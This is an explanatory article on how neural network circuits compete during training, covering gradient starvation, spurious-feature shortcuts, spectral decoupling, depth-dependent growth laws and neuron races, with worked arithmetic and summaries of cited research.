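# Competition between circuits during neural network training

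## What does it mean to say that circuits compete during training?

A neural network can usually reduce the same error in more than one way, and each way depends on a different part of the network, called a circuit. Circuits compete during training when, as one grows stronger, another grows more slowly, stops growing or shrinks. The best-known case is a network that first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) summarises one explanation of this delay as a competition between a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, and a generalising circuit, which forms slowly but needs smaller weights.

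### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long series of additions and multiplications, with some simple nonlinear steps in between. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what it does with an input. Training begins with random weights and a set of examples with known correct answers. For each example, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible answer, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one.

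The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network did. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. An example adds nothing to the loss when that probability is one, and its contribution grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

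When there are only two possible answers, the loss depends on the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured the margin in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave the model sentences that break off just before a name. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and a margin of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model still gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because it also assigned some probability to every other word in its vocabulary.

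Gradient descent is the procedure that changes the weights. For each weight w it computes the slope of the loss L, that is, how much L would rise or fall if w changed slightly, and then moves w a short way downhill:

w ← w − λ · ∂L/∂w

Here λ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and ∂L/∂w is the slope. The gradient signal for a set of weights is the size and direction of the change this rule makes to them because of the training loss.

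Consider a network with a single weight w, two possible answers and one training example, where the margin equals w. The loss is then log(1 + e^−w). At w = 0 the network gives each answer a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the slope is −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the first update moves w to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The slope is now −0.38, so the second update is smaller and moves w to 0.88. In this example, the size of the slope equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer, so each update reduces the size of the next. The slope never reaches zero, so w would keep increasing for as long as training continued.

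Most training also uses weight decay, which adds a penalty for the overall size of the weights. The parameter norm measures this size and is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) write the full loss as the cross-entropy plus α times half the squared parameter norm, where the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. In the one-weight example with α = 0.1, the weight settles at about w = 1.63, where the push from the cross-entropy and the pull from the penalty cancel. Without training examples, the penalty would shrink the weight to zero.

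### What counts as a circuit

The term "circuit" comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that takes trained networks apart to find out how they work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, consisting of a set of features and the weights that connect them. They used "feature" to mean a direction in the space of a layer's activity, often a single neuron, that responds to something recognisable. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found neurons that respond to curves and traced how the network builds them from simpler detectors of lines and early curves. A positive weight between two neurons means that the first excites the second, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it, so a researcher can work out from the weights how the network detects curves. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than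 a dozen features. They presented their account of features and circuits as a speculative claim to be tested.

Later work on language models described circuits in terms of larger parts. These models are transformers, which consist of layers of attention heads (units that carry information from one word position to another) and blocks of neurons that process each position separately. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for the Mary-and-John task that consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group detects that a name has occurred twice, another steers attention away from the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues note that this definition of a circuit is coarser than the original, since its parts are whole components instead of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows the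 nodes of a circuit to be either components or features and defines the edges as the flow of information between them.

Papers on training often use "circuit" even more loosely. Varma and colleagues apply it to any internal mechanism by which a network works, provided the mechanism runs all the way from the input to the logits. Such a circuit amounts to a complete classifier, with its own logits, loss and parameter norm. They also use the term for a whole family of circuits that carry out the same algorithm in different ways. This loose definition helps in comparing the parameter norms of two solutions, because each solution must be assigned a norm, which is hard to do for a group of attention heads that also serve other tasks. However, the definition does not identify which weights belong to which circuit.

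Even under the strict usage, a circuit's boundaries are uncertain, so a claim that two circuits compete depends partly on a researcher's decision to treat them as separate. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name only after the experimenter disables the heads that normally do so, and their 26-head circuit failed the hardest of their own completeness tests. In *Easing Optimization Paths*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) concede that drawing the boundary can be somewhat subjective.

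### What counts as competition

Two circuits compete during training if strengthening one reduces the growth, or the final strength, of the other. We can see both effects by adding a second weight to the earlier example, so that the margin is the sum of two weights. Both start at zero, and either alone could classify the example correctly. The first update raises each weight to 0.5, as before, but the margin is now 1.0 instead of 0.5, so the slope is −0.27 instead of −0.38. Each weight then grows more slowly than it would have alone. With the same weight decay as before, each settles at about 1.06 instead of 1.63. The network as a whole still does better, because the combined margin of 2.13 is larger than one weight could reach.

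The definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Seeing one circuit rise while another falls is therefore weak evidence of competition, because the second might have fallen anyway. Odonnat and colleagues trained a small transformer to add up the first five numbers in a sequence of eight (keeping only the remainder after division by a small number) and to ignore the last three. Early in training, some updates increased attention to the irrelevant numbers, perhaps because the network could use them to memorise particular batches. Attention to the relevant five grew more steadily, and by the end attention to the other three had faded. Odonnat and colleagues propose that updates strengthen and weaken the spurious connections more or less at random, whereas the useful connections help on every batch. That process could remove the spurious connections even if no other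 circuit competed with them. They also point out that a single update can strengthen several circuits at once. For example, if the input contains the same information twice, gradient descent will strengthen the routes from both copies.

Experiments that change the speed or strength of one circuit and observe the other provide better evidence, because they test the comparison that the definition requires. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports training runs that end in one of two ways, with few results in between. Either the network develops an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predicts the same continuation, or it relies on memorised solutions. The paper attributes this divide to a "kinetic competition between subcircuits", in which the outcome depends on how fast each one forms. One of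 its experiments speeds up memorisation by feeding the identity of the task directly into one of the network's layers.

Competition during training affects how strong each circuit becomes, whereas competition in a trained network affects which circuit has more influence on a particular output. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied the second kind in GPT-2 small. In one example, the prompt stated that Google developed the iPhone, and the model then had to complete a sentence about who developed it. This set the model's recall of the correct answer, Apple, against its tendency to copy from the prompt. The model favored the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Its weights were fixed, so the result doesn't show whether either mechanism held back the other's growth during training.

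### What circuits compete for

Researchers have named three things that one circuit can deprive another of: gradient signal, parameter norm, and shared components or capacity.

In the two-weight example, the weights compete for gradient signal. Both respond to the same remaining error, so whatever reduces that error reduces the signal for both. If one circuit gets far enough ahead on the examples that both could handle, the other may receive almost no signal, which is called gradient starvation. This can happen even between circuits that share no weights, provided that their outputs add to the same logits and they are useful on the same examples.

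Parameter norm matters when training includes weight decay. To explain how a network moves from memorising to generalising, Varma and colleagues write that norm is "reallocated" from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. They sensibly put the word in quotation marks themselves, because weight decay does not set a fixed budget. In the two-weight example, the combined norm settles at about 1.50, less than the 1.63 that the single weight reached by itself, so the two weights are not dividing a constant total. If two circuits use separate weights, the penalty on one does not depend on the size of the other. The circuits affect each other through the cross-entropy. Once one circuit supplies most of the margin, the other's weights reduce the loss by too little to offset their penalty, so they shrink. Which circuit shrinks depends largely on circuit efficiency, meaning how large a logit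 a circuit produces for a given parameter norm.

Circuits that share components or capacity compete in some cases but not others. Some conflicts follow from a component's arithmetic. The attention that a head distributes over the words of a text always adds up to one, so when one circuit needs more of it on one word, less remains for a circuit that uses the same head to look at another. Conflicts over capacity are harder to establish. GPT-2 small passes information between layers as a list of 768 numbers for each word, and many researchers suspect that language models represent far more features than there are numbers in such a list. Features would then overlap, and a change that sharpens one could blur another. Barez and colleagues stress that this idea, the superposition hypothesis, remains unproven for large language models. Varma and colleagues list limited capacity and interference between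 circuits among the constraints that their theory leaves out. Sharing can also help circuits, since two circuits that read from the same curve detector both benefit when it improves.

### The question behind the word

When two animals compete for food, each has something to lose. The arithmetic in the example above shows nothing comparable for the weights. One rule lowers one number, and the slower growth of each weight follows from the formula. The question for what follows is whether "competition" means a conflict between units that have something at stake, or a pattern that appears as training minimises a single quantity.

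Varma and colleagues use the second description, in which gradient descent strengthens one circuit and weakens another to lower the loss. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* treats the solutions present in an untrained network as species in an ecosystem, where resources are scarce and the fittest survive. Two other accounts are closer to the first description. The informal essay *Selection processes for subagents* discusses what kinds of training might produce several agents inside one network. In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory, outlined in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), past reinforcement builds "shards" that each influence decisions in certain contexts.

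## How can one circuit deprive another of gradient signal?

The two-weight example had a single training case, which both weights could handle equally well. Real training sets contain many cases, and a circuit may help on some and be useless or misleading on others. The amount of gradient signal one circuit leaves for another depends largely on how many cases the first gets wrong or cannot handle.

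Papers on this subject usually cover features of the data, such as the brightness of a photograph, instead of circuits. Competition between two features then means competition between the circuits that detect them and turn them into a score.

### How a large margin shrinks the signal

With two possible answers, the loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^−m), the logistic loss. The push that this example gives to a weight w is

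−∂L/∂w = σ(−m) · ∂m/∂w, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The factor ∂m/∂w measures how much a small increase in w would raise the margin, and it differs from weight to weight. The factor σ(−m), the probability of the wrong answer, depends only on the total margin, so it is the same for every weight, whichever circuit produced that margin. It equals 0.5 at margin 0, 0.12 at margin 2 and 0.018 at margin 4. A circuit that could still add as much to the margin therefore gets about 1/28 as much gradient signal from an example at margin 4 as from one at margin 0.

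Suppose that feature A occurs in 90% of the training examples and feature B in all of them, and that either is enough to identify the right answer. At the start every margin is zero, and B's average signal is 0.5 (taking ∂m/∂w to be 1). If A's circuit brings its examples to margin 4 before B's circuit has grown at all, B's average signal falls to

0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.066

or about 13% of what it was. Three quarters of that remainder comes from the 10% of examples that lack A. If A's circuit went on to margin 8, B's signal would be just over 0.05, nearly all of it from those same examples. It could not fall further until B's own circuit began to classify them. If A occurred in every example, there would be no such floor, and B's signal would be 0.018 at margin 4 and 0.0003 at margin 8.

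In one small experiment, the gradient came increasingly from examples the network had not yet learned to classify. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, trained a network with one hidden layer on noisy artificial data, in which 30 hidden patterns made up two classes. As the network learned to classify most examples correctly, those that noise had made similar to the opposite class accounted for a growing share of the loss. By about the sixth pass through the data, they dominated the loss and largely determined the gradient's direction. The experiment did not test whether learning one feature held back another.

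The gradient signal also depends on the loss function. Under the hinge loss, an alternative to cross-entropy, an example gives its full signal until its margin reaches 1 and none afterwards.

### Where the name comes from

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), which analyses a network with one hidden layer that sorts examples into two classes. Every example of the first class contains a common feature, but only a fraction p also contains a rarer one. Neither feature occurs in the second class, so an example with the rarer feature always belongs to the first.

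Training stops once the network assigns every first-class example to its class with confidence 1 − δ. The theorem then limits the network's confidence when it sees the rarer feature alone:

confidence ≤ σ(p · log((1 − δ)/δ))

The logarithm is the margin that corresponds to confidence 1 − δ. The rarer feature can therefore supply at most a fraction p of the margin that the common feature supplies. This gives the following upper limits on confidence in the rarer feature:

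| Confidence at which training stops | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

Rarity explains part of this gap, since a feature that occurs in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the updates. But rarity alone would have a much smaller effect. If two features have one weight each and never occur in the same example, and one is ten times as common as the other, the network reaches about 99.9% confidence in the rare feature by the time it reaches 99.99% in the common one. This is because the rare feature's examples stay unsolved for longer and keep supplying gradient signal. In the theorem's setting, the common feature solves those examples first, which limits confidence in the rare feature to 72%.

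The proof needs strong assumptions. The two classes must be linearly separable (a straight boundary can divide them), and they must activate different neurons at the start of training. The basic version also assumes that the initial weights already favour the common feature. An appendix relaxes this last assumption, which makes the limit slightly looser.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, 12,500 of each. They first rescaled the pixels so that every cat picture was dark, with values from 0 to 127, and every dog picture was bright, with values from 128 to 255. The classifier scored 100% on both the training set and new pictures altered in the same way. On unaltered test pictures it scored 43.2%, worse than guessing.

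The researchers concluded that brightness had deprived all the other features of gradient signal. The result shows that the network's answers followed brightness, but not that the network had failed to learn about whiskers or the shapes of the animals. To establish that, they would have had to look for this information in the hidden layers. The set-up was also extreme, because brightness gave the right answer on every training picture, so nothing stopped the signal for other features from falling toward zero.

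### A definition based on singular directions

Two years later, *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gave a more general definition. It assumes a network so wide that its weights barely move during training, which makes its output approximately a linear function of the weights. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. Training is then determined by a single table with a row for each training example and a column for each weight. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the output for that example. Multiplying each row by its example's label, +1 or −1, makes an entry positive when increasing the weight raises the example's margin.

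A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits the table into three matrices, U, S and V:

YΦ = U S Vᵀ

Here Φ is the table and Y contains the labels. Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature as a row of Vᵀ, which is a direction in weight space, or a fixed combination of weight changes. The matching number in S, written s, is the feature's strength, and the matching column of U gives the amount of the feature in each example. The network's response to a feature, z, is the sum of all examples' margins, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.

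Feature i starves feature j if the final response to j falls as the strength of i rises:

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

The star marks the value at the end of training. (The printed definition has i in place of j in the numerator, but the sentence after it and the theorem make the meaning clear.) Competition in this sense concerns final strength.

A theorem on gradient starvation gives conditions under which it must occur. The data contain two features of unequal strength, and each example consists mostly of one feature with a small amount of the other. The network trains on two classes with cross-entropy and weight decay. Under these conditions, making the stronger feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The argument depends on the mixing, because if each feature occurred in only one example, the equations would separate and neither feature would affect the other.

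They illustrated the theorem with a toy problem of two examples. The margin of one example was 0.6 times the response to the stronger feature plus 0.8 times the response to the weaker one, so the stronger feature could supply part of the margin that the weaker one would otherwise have had to supply. As they raised one feature's strength from 2 to 6 and held the other's at 2, the final response to the strengthened feature rose and the response to the other fell.

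Another of their experiments used an ordinary network with 500 hidden neurons and two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. When the crescents interlocked slightly, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position of each point. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap that a straight boundary could pass through. The network then separated the groups almost entirely by horizontal position and put the boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curve. This is fairly good evidence of competition, because the vertical position lost influence when the only change was to make the horizontal position sufficient.

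The theory describes linearised networks, in which the features are fixed before training begins, whereas the circuits in most of this literature form during training. The theorem also covers only two features and two classes, though Pezeshki and colleagues expected the same reasoning to hold for more of both. They trained ordinary networks, outside the linearised regime, to test whether a remedy they derived from the theory would work in practice.

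### Spectral decoupling

The remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's output. With two classes and a single output, the size of the output equals the size of the margin, so the loss on each example becomes

log(1 + e^−m) + (α/2) · m²

where α again sets the strength of the penalty. Under ordinary weight decay, the final weights are a sum of contributions from all the training examples, each in proportion to its σ(−m). The margin of one example therefore depends on how well the network handles every other example that shares a feature with it. Under spectral decoupling, training settles where

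σ(−m) = α · m

No other example appears in this equation. With α = 0.1, every example settles at a margin of 1.63, provided the network has enough weights to fit each example separately. The final response to each feature then depends only on these margins and on how much of the feature each example contains, so making one feature stronger no longer changes the final response to another.

Intuitively, training can lower the loss on an example by increasing the network's confidence in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. More confidence in the old feature also raises the output on every other example that contains it, which increases the penalty.

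However, spectral decoupling does not remove every kind of competition. In the two-weight example, the penalty on the output holds the sum of the weights at 1.63. If both start at zero, each settles at about 0.82, half of what it would reach alone. The theory does not count this as starvation because it treats two cues that occur together in the same proportion in every example as one feature, since they form a single singular direction.

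Pezeshki and colleagues compared ordinary training with spectral decoupling on several image tasks:

| Task | What the test measures | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | Accuracy on images altered to cause errors | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | Accuracy on images altered to cause errors | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Colored MNIST (handwritten digits) | Accuracy when colour points to the wrong answer | 23.7% | 68.4% |
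| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | Accuracy on blond men, the rarest group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In Colored MNIST, the network must distinguish low digits from high ones. Colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the best possible score is 75%. Spectral decoupling did not stop the network from learning colour. On blank coloured images, the networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both were still predicting the label that each colour had usually accompanied in training. But the network with spectral decoupling made much less confident predictions from colour, and when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

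These scores probably overstate what the method would achieve on a new problem. For Colored MNIST, every method's settings were tuned on the test data, as the paper discloses. For CelebA, the team used a modified penalty and chose its four settings to get the best result on the worst-performing group, and average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The scores also measure accuracy, not the response to each feature, so they don't show whether the method worked by relieving starvation.

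Starvation can also be useful. Both papers suggest that ignoring weaker features may keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set, as long as the dominant feature also works on new data.

### Slowed, weakened or absent

The main objection to the theory is that networks often learn the neglected feature anyway. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that relied on a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. One dataset, Waterbirds, consists of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained a network on a version in which the background always matched the bird. The network scored 38.4% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When they replaced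 the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94% on its worse class, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds.

That network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned about birds before any background could interfere. A second set of experiments avoids this problem by using networks with no earlier training. Its images, called Dominoes, show a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half alone and scored 0% on images where the halves conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier on the activity of the network's last convolutional layer. It identified the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed other digits or items of clothing. It failed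 with cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart, but succeeded when the two halves disagreed in 1% of the training images.

The floor on the signal would explain the difference this 1% makes, since the conflicting images keep supplying signal however large the margin on the others becomes. Without conflicting images, the harder feature gets a useful signal only until the easier one has produced large margins. This may be long enough for the network to learn clothing but not trucks.

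If a network has already learned the feature it appears to be missing, changing how much weight the output gives that feature should be enough to improve accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the final layer of each trained network with one fitted on a small set of data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. The CelebA result weakens the case that Pezeshki and colleagues made with the same dataset. They had more than doubled accuracy on blond men by changing how the whole network trained, but retraining one layer achieves at least as much, although it needs data with known groups. Ordinary training had evidently produced usable detectors for hair colour but given them too little influence on the output. Under Varma and colleagues' definition, in which a circuit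 runs from input to logits, the hair-colour circuit was therefore weak rather than missing.

Gradient starvation can also delay a circuit without preventing it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out by how much. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction c of the examples, and its circuit has reached the best margin that this permits, log(c/(1 − c)). The network then gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 − c on the examples where the feature agrees and c on those where it misleads. The average signal for the core feature, the one that really determines the label, is

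c · (1 − c) + (1 − c) · c = 2c(1 − c)

Without the spurious correlation, the signal would have been 0.5, so the correlation multiplies it by 4c(1 − c). That leaves 36% of the signal when c is 0.9, 19% when c is 0.95 and 4% when c is 0.99. In the earlier example with features A and B, only 13% was left, even though A was also useful on 90% of the examples. The difference is that A was missing from the other 10%, while the spurious feature is misleading on them. Those misleading examples limit the spurious feature's margin, and each one supplies more signal than an example where A was missing.

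The experiments largely support this. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the core feature was whether ten particular entries contained an even or odd number of −1s, and the spurious feature was the same property of four other entries. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more. Strengthening the correlation had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the network eventually computed the core feature perfectly. Largely separate groups of neurons encoded the two features, which explains why retraining the last layer works. Retraining can reduce the influence of the spurious group and increase that of the core group. The spurious group mostly persisted after the network had learned the core feature.

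These networks were trained on fresh examples at every step, which is a favourable condition. With limited data, the slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance. One likely reason is that a network can memorise a small number of exceptions, after which they supply almost no gradient signal. Neurons that have specialised in the spurious feature may also stop responding to the core one, so a very small network might never learn it.

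*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a stronger result on how one circuit can keep another from forming. The correct label depends on whether two entries of the input are equal, but a third entry agrees with the label in nearly all examples. The paper analyses all of a two-layer network's training without linearising the network. The weights for the third entry grow exponentially at first. Large margins on the majority of examples then slow all further learning, and the weights for the real rule stay small.

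The theorem shows that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions if the share of exceptions shrinks quickly enough as the inputs get longer. This happens after about as much training as the network would need to learn the real rule by itself. The theorem covers only that point in training, so it does not rule out later learning. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule in neurons separate from those for the shortcut, much as Qiu and colleagues had found.

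So "starved" should usually mean that a circuit develops slowly or ends up with too little influence on the output. A circuit is most likely to be missing entirely when its feature is much harder to learn than a competing feature that has almost no exceptions, or when training ends early.

Zhang and Liu's experiment in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (October 2026) comes closer to a direct intervention, although it concerns feature competition in general. They gave small networks a task with many irrelevant inputs. Accuracy on the hardest examples stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, with all 20 optimiser configurations they tried. They then froze the weights attached to the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, so that the inputs still reached the network but training could not adapt to them. Accuracy on these examples rose to between 68% and 71% with the three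 optimisers they tested this way. Masking the same inputs after ordinary training did not help, so the damage must have happened during training.

Starvation would explain this if the irrelevant inputs let the network fit training examples by chance, which would raise the margins on those examples and remove the gradient signal for the real rule. Zhang and Liu did not measure that signal, and they chose the learning rate separately for each condition. They also acknowledge that retraining the output layer might still recover the rule from the networks that failed. In another of their tasks, performance on the hardest examples stayed near chance even after they removed every irrelevant and misleading input, so competition from those inputs could not have been the only obstacle.

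## What decides which circuit gets ahead first?

Gradient starvation favours whichever circuit produces large margins first. In the two-weight example, neither weight got ahead, because both started at zero and received the same gradient signal. Leaving weight decay aside, a weight that started 0.001 ahead would still have been only 0.001 ahead once the margin was large. In most circuits, however, a small early lead can become a large one, because they run through several layers whose weights multiply one another.

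### Why a circuit's growth depends on its size

Suppose a circuit carries a feature to the output through L layers, with one weight in each. Its strength w is the product of those weights:

w = a₁ · a₂ · … · a_L

Let g be the rate at which w, the product of the layers' weights, would grow if it were a single weight. Each layer's weight then grows at a rate of g times the product of the other layers' weights. In a two-layer circuit, each weight grows at a rate of 0.1g if both weights are 0.1, and five times as fast for the same g if both are 0.5.

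The arithmetic is simplest when the layers are balanced, so that every weight has the same value a and w = a^L. Each weight then grows at the rate

da/dt = g · a^(L−1)

The strength changes through all L weights at once, which gives

dw/dt = L · a^(L−1) · da/dt = L · g · a^(2L−2)

and, since a = w^(1/L),

dw/dt = L · g · w^(2−2/L)

With one layer, the exponent relating a circuit's growth rate to its strength is 0, so growth does not depend on strength. With two layers it is 1, so growth is proportional to strength. With three it is 4/3, so a circuit that doubles in strength grows about 2.5 times as fast.

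Now take two circuits that receive the same signal. Dividing one growth law by the other cancels g, so the relation between the two strengths holds even if the signal changes during training. With two layers the result is dw₁/dw₂ = w₁/w₂, which means that a 2:1 head start stays 2:1. With three layers it is dw₁/dw₂ = (w₁/w₂)^(4/3), and integrating shows that the following difference stays constant:

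w₂^(−1/3) − w₁^(−1/3)

If the circuits start at 0.002 and 0.001, these inverse cube roots are 7.94 and 10, so the difference is 2.06. When the leader reaches 1, its inverse cube root is also 1, and the follower's must be 3.06. The follower's strength is therefore 1/3.06³, or about 0.035. The same calculation for other depths gives:

| Layers | Growth law | Follower's strength when the leader reaches 1 | Lead |
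|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dw/dt = g | 0.999 | about 1:1 |
| 2 | dw/dt = 2g · w | 0.5 | 2:1 |
| 3 | dw/dt = 3g · w^(4/3) | 0.035 | 29:1 |
| 4 | dw/dt = 4g · w^(3/2) | 0.0095 | 105:1 |

Most of the gap opens late. If g is constant, the three-layer leader has a strength of only 0.011 and a lead of about 3:1 halfway through the time it takes to reach 1. At that point, neither circuit has much effect on the output.

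### Parallel pathways

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analyzes what this kind of growth does when several pathways can carry the same feature. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. The network in the paper splits into separate pathways whose outputs are added at the end, and all the pathways train on one squared error.

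Singular value decomposition of the correlation between inputs and desired outputs splits the task into independent features. For a feature of strength S, every pathway receives a signal proportional to S minus the pathways' total contribution. Each pathway's contribution therefore reduces the signal for the rest, so the pathways compete in the full sense. Training stops when the contributions add up to S, but S does not determine how the pathways divide it. Once a feature is strong enough for the layers to become roughly balanced, the equations reduce to the growth law above.

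In simulations with two pathways, the network learned to match eight items to 15 properties. With two layers of weights, the pathways shared each feature more or less evenly. With three or four layers the shares were unequal, and with seven, each of the strongest features ended up mostly in one pathway. With different random starting weights, the same feature could end up in the other pathway. The general trend was the same when Shi and colleagues added either of two common nonlinear functions, one of them ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

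When two pathways have equal depth, chance decides which one gets ahead because nothing else distinguishes them. In an infinitely wide network, the random differences between them would average out and they would share every feature equally. At any finite width, some difference remains, and training amplifies it.

Shi and colleagues compare this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 whose designers had split it across two processors. One half learned mostly about colour and the other mostly about texture. The theory explains why a feature might settle in one half, but not why different features should go to different halves, since one pathway could win several of them.

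### Alignment and races between neurons

The growth law so far assumes that both circuits receive the same signal. In practice, one circuit may suit the task better than the other from the start, and then even a two-layer circuit can steadily pull ahead.

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) studies this question in two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each hidden neuron connects the input to the logits through its incoming and outgoing weights, so a single neuron is a very small circuit in Varma and colleagues' sense. The direction of its incoming weight vector determines which inputs it responds to, and the vector's length determines how strongly it responds.

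Early training mostly changes each neuron's direction. A neuron that favours the first class turns towards a target that is roughly the sum of the first-class examples that activate it minus the sum of the second-class ones. Neurons that start out pointing in similar directions are activated by similar examples, so they turn towards the same target. Pinson calls this mutual alignment.

A neuron far from its target turns quickly but hardly grows. As it gets closer, its growth "unlocks". If A is the length of its incoming weights multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights, and δ is the remaining angle to the target, then

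dA/dt is proportional to A · cos δ

This is the two-layer growth law with a signal that differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose two neurons start at the same size, one at 26° from the target and the other at 53°, with cosines of about 0.9 and 0.6. If the angles change slowly, then by the time the first neuron has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown only a hundredfold. The second would need to start ten times as large as the first to reach the same size by then.

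The neurons grow without affecting one another until the leading ones become large enough to reduce the error. At that point, in Pinson's terms, the race ends. The smaller error reduces the gradient signal for every neuron with the same target, so the slower ones stay small.

Pinson tested the account by training a network with 250 hidden neurons on small greyscale photographs, with aeroplanes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. With 200 training images and very small starting weights, a neuron's angle just before the loss fell predicted its final size very well, and its angle before any training predicted it fairly well. Many neurons also became near-duplicates, and merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With more typical starting weights, or with 2,000 images, the angle still helped predict final size, but the exponential growth was less distinct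 and neurons could no longer be merged without harming the network.

In 2019, Frankle and Carbin used the name "lottery tickets" for small subnetworks that perform about as well as the full network when trained alone from their original starting weights. Pinson suggests that these subnetworks consist of neurons that happened to start close to a useful direction.

### Frequencies within a neuron

A similar race can take place inside one neuron. The best-studied example is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus p of 23, 20 + 5 gives 2. A network can solve the task by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. The circle of frequency k has the number t at the angle 2πkt/p, so each step from one number to the next covers k/p of a full turn, and the numbers need not appear in order. When p is an odd prime, there are (p − 1)/2 different circles,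 and a solution could be based on any of them.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on all 529 pairs of numbers for p = 23. Each neuron's random starting weights mixed all 11 frequencies, but after training they followed a nearly perfect wave of a single frequency.

For each frequency, a neuron has an input magnitude α, an output magnitude β and two phases, which give the positions of the input and output waves. The frequency contributes most when the output phase is twice the input phase. Its misalignment D is the gap between the two. For a network whose neurons square their input, which is easier to analyse than ReLU, He and colleagues derived these approximate equations for early training:

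dα/dt ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

These are the growth equations for a circuit of strength α²β, since squaring the input makes α count twice. The exponent is therefore 4/3, as in the three-layer case, and p · cos D replaces g. Misalignment also shrinks over time, faster when the magnitudes are larger. A frequency that starts close to alignment thus grows sooner, and its growth speeds up its alignment. One that starts more than a quarter-turn out of alignment shrinks before it begins to grow.

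In their Corollary 6.1, every frequency in a neuron starts with the same small magnitude κ and a random phase. The frequency with the smallest initial misalignment then comes to dominate the neuron with probability at least 1 − Θ̃(p^−c), where c is a constant and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. A frequency dominates when every other frequency's output magnitude has fallen below a chosen fraction of its own. This takes time at most of the order of log p/(pκ), again leaving out slowly varying factors.

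The proof assumes the squared activation, training on every possible pair, and updates small enough to treat training as continuous. It also assumes weights small enough that the network gives every answer nearly equal probability, because each neuron can be analysed separately only under that condition. The corollary covers only alignment, because the magnitudes start equal. He and colleagues show the effect of initial magnitude in simulations, where frequencies that started larger and better aligned were larger after the same amount of training.

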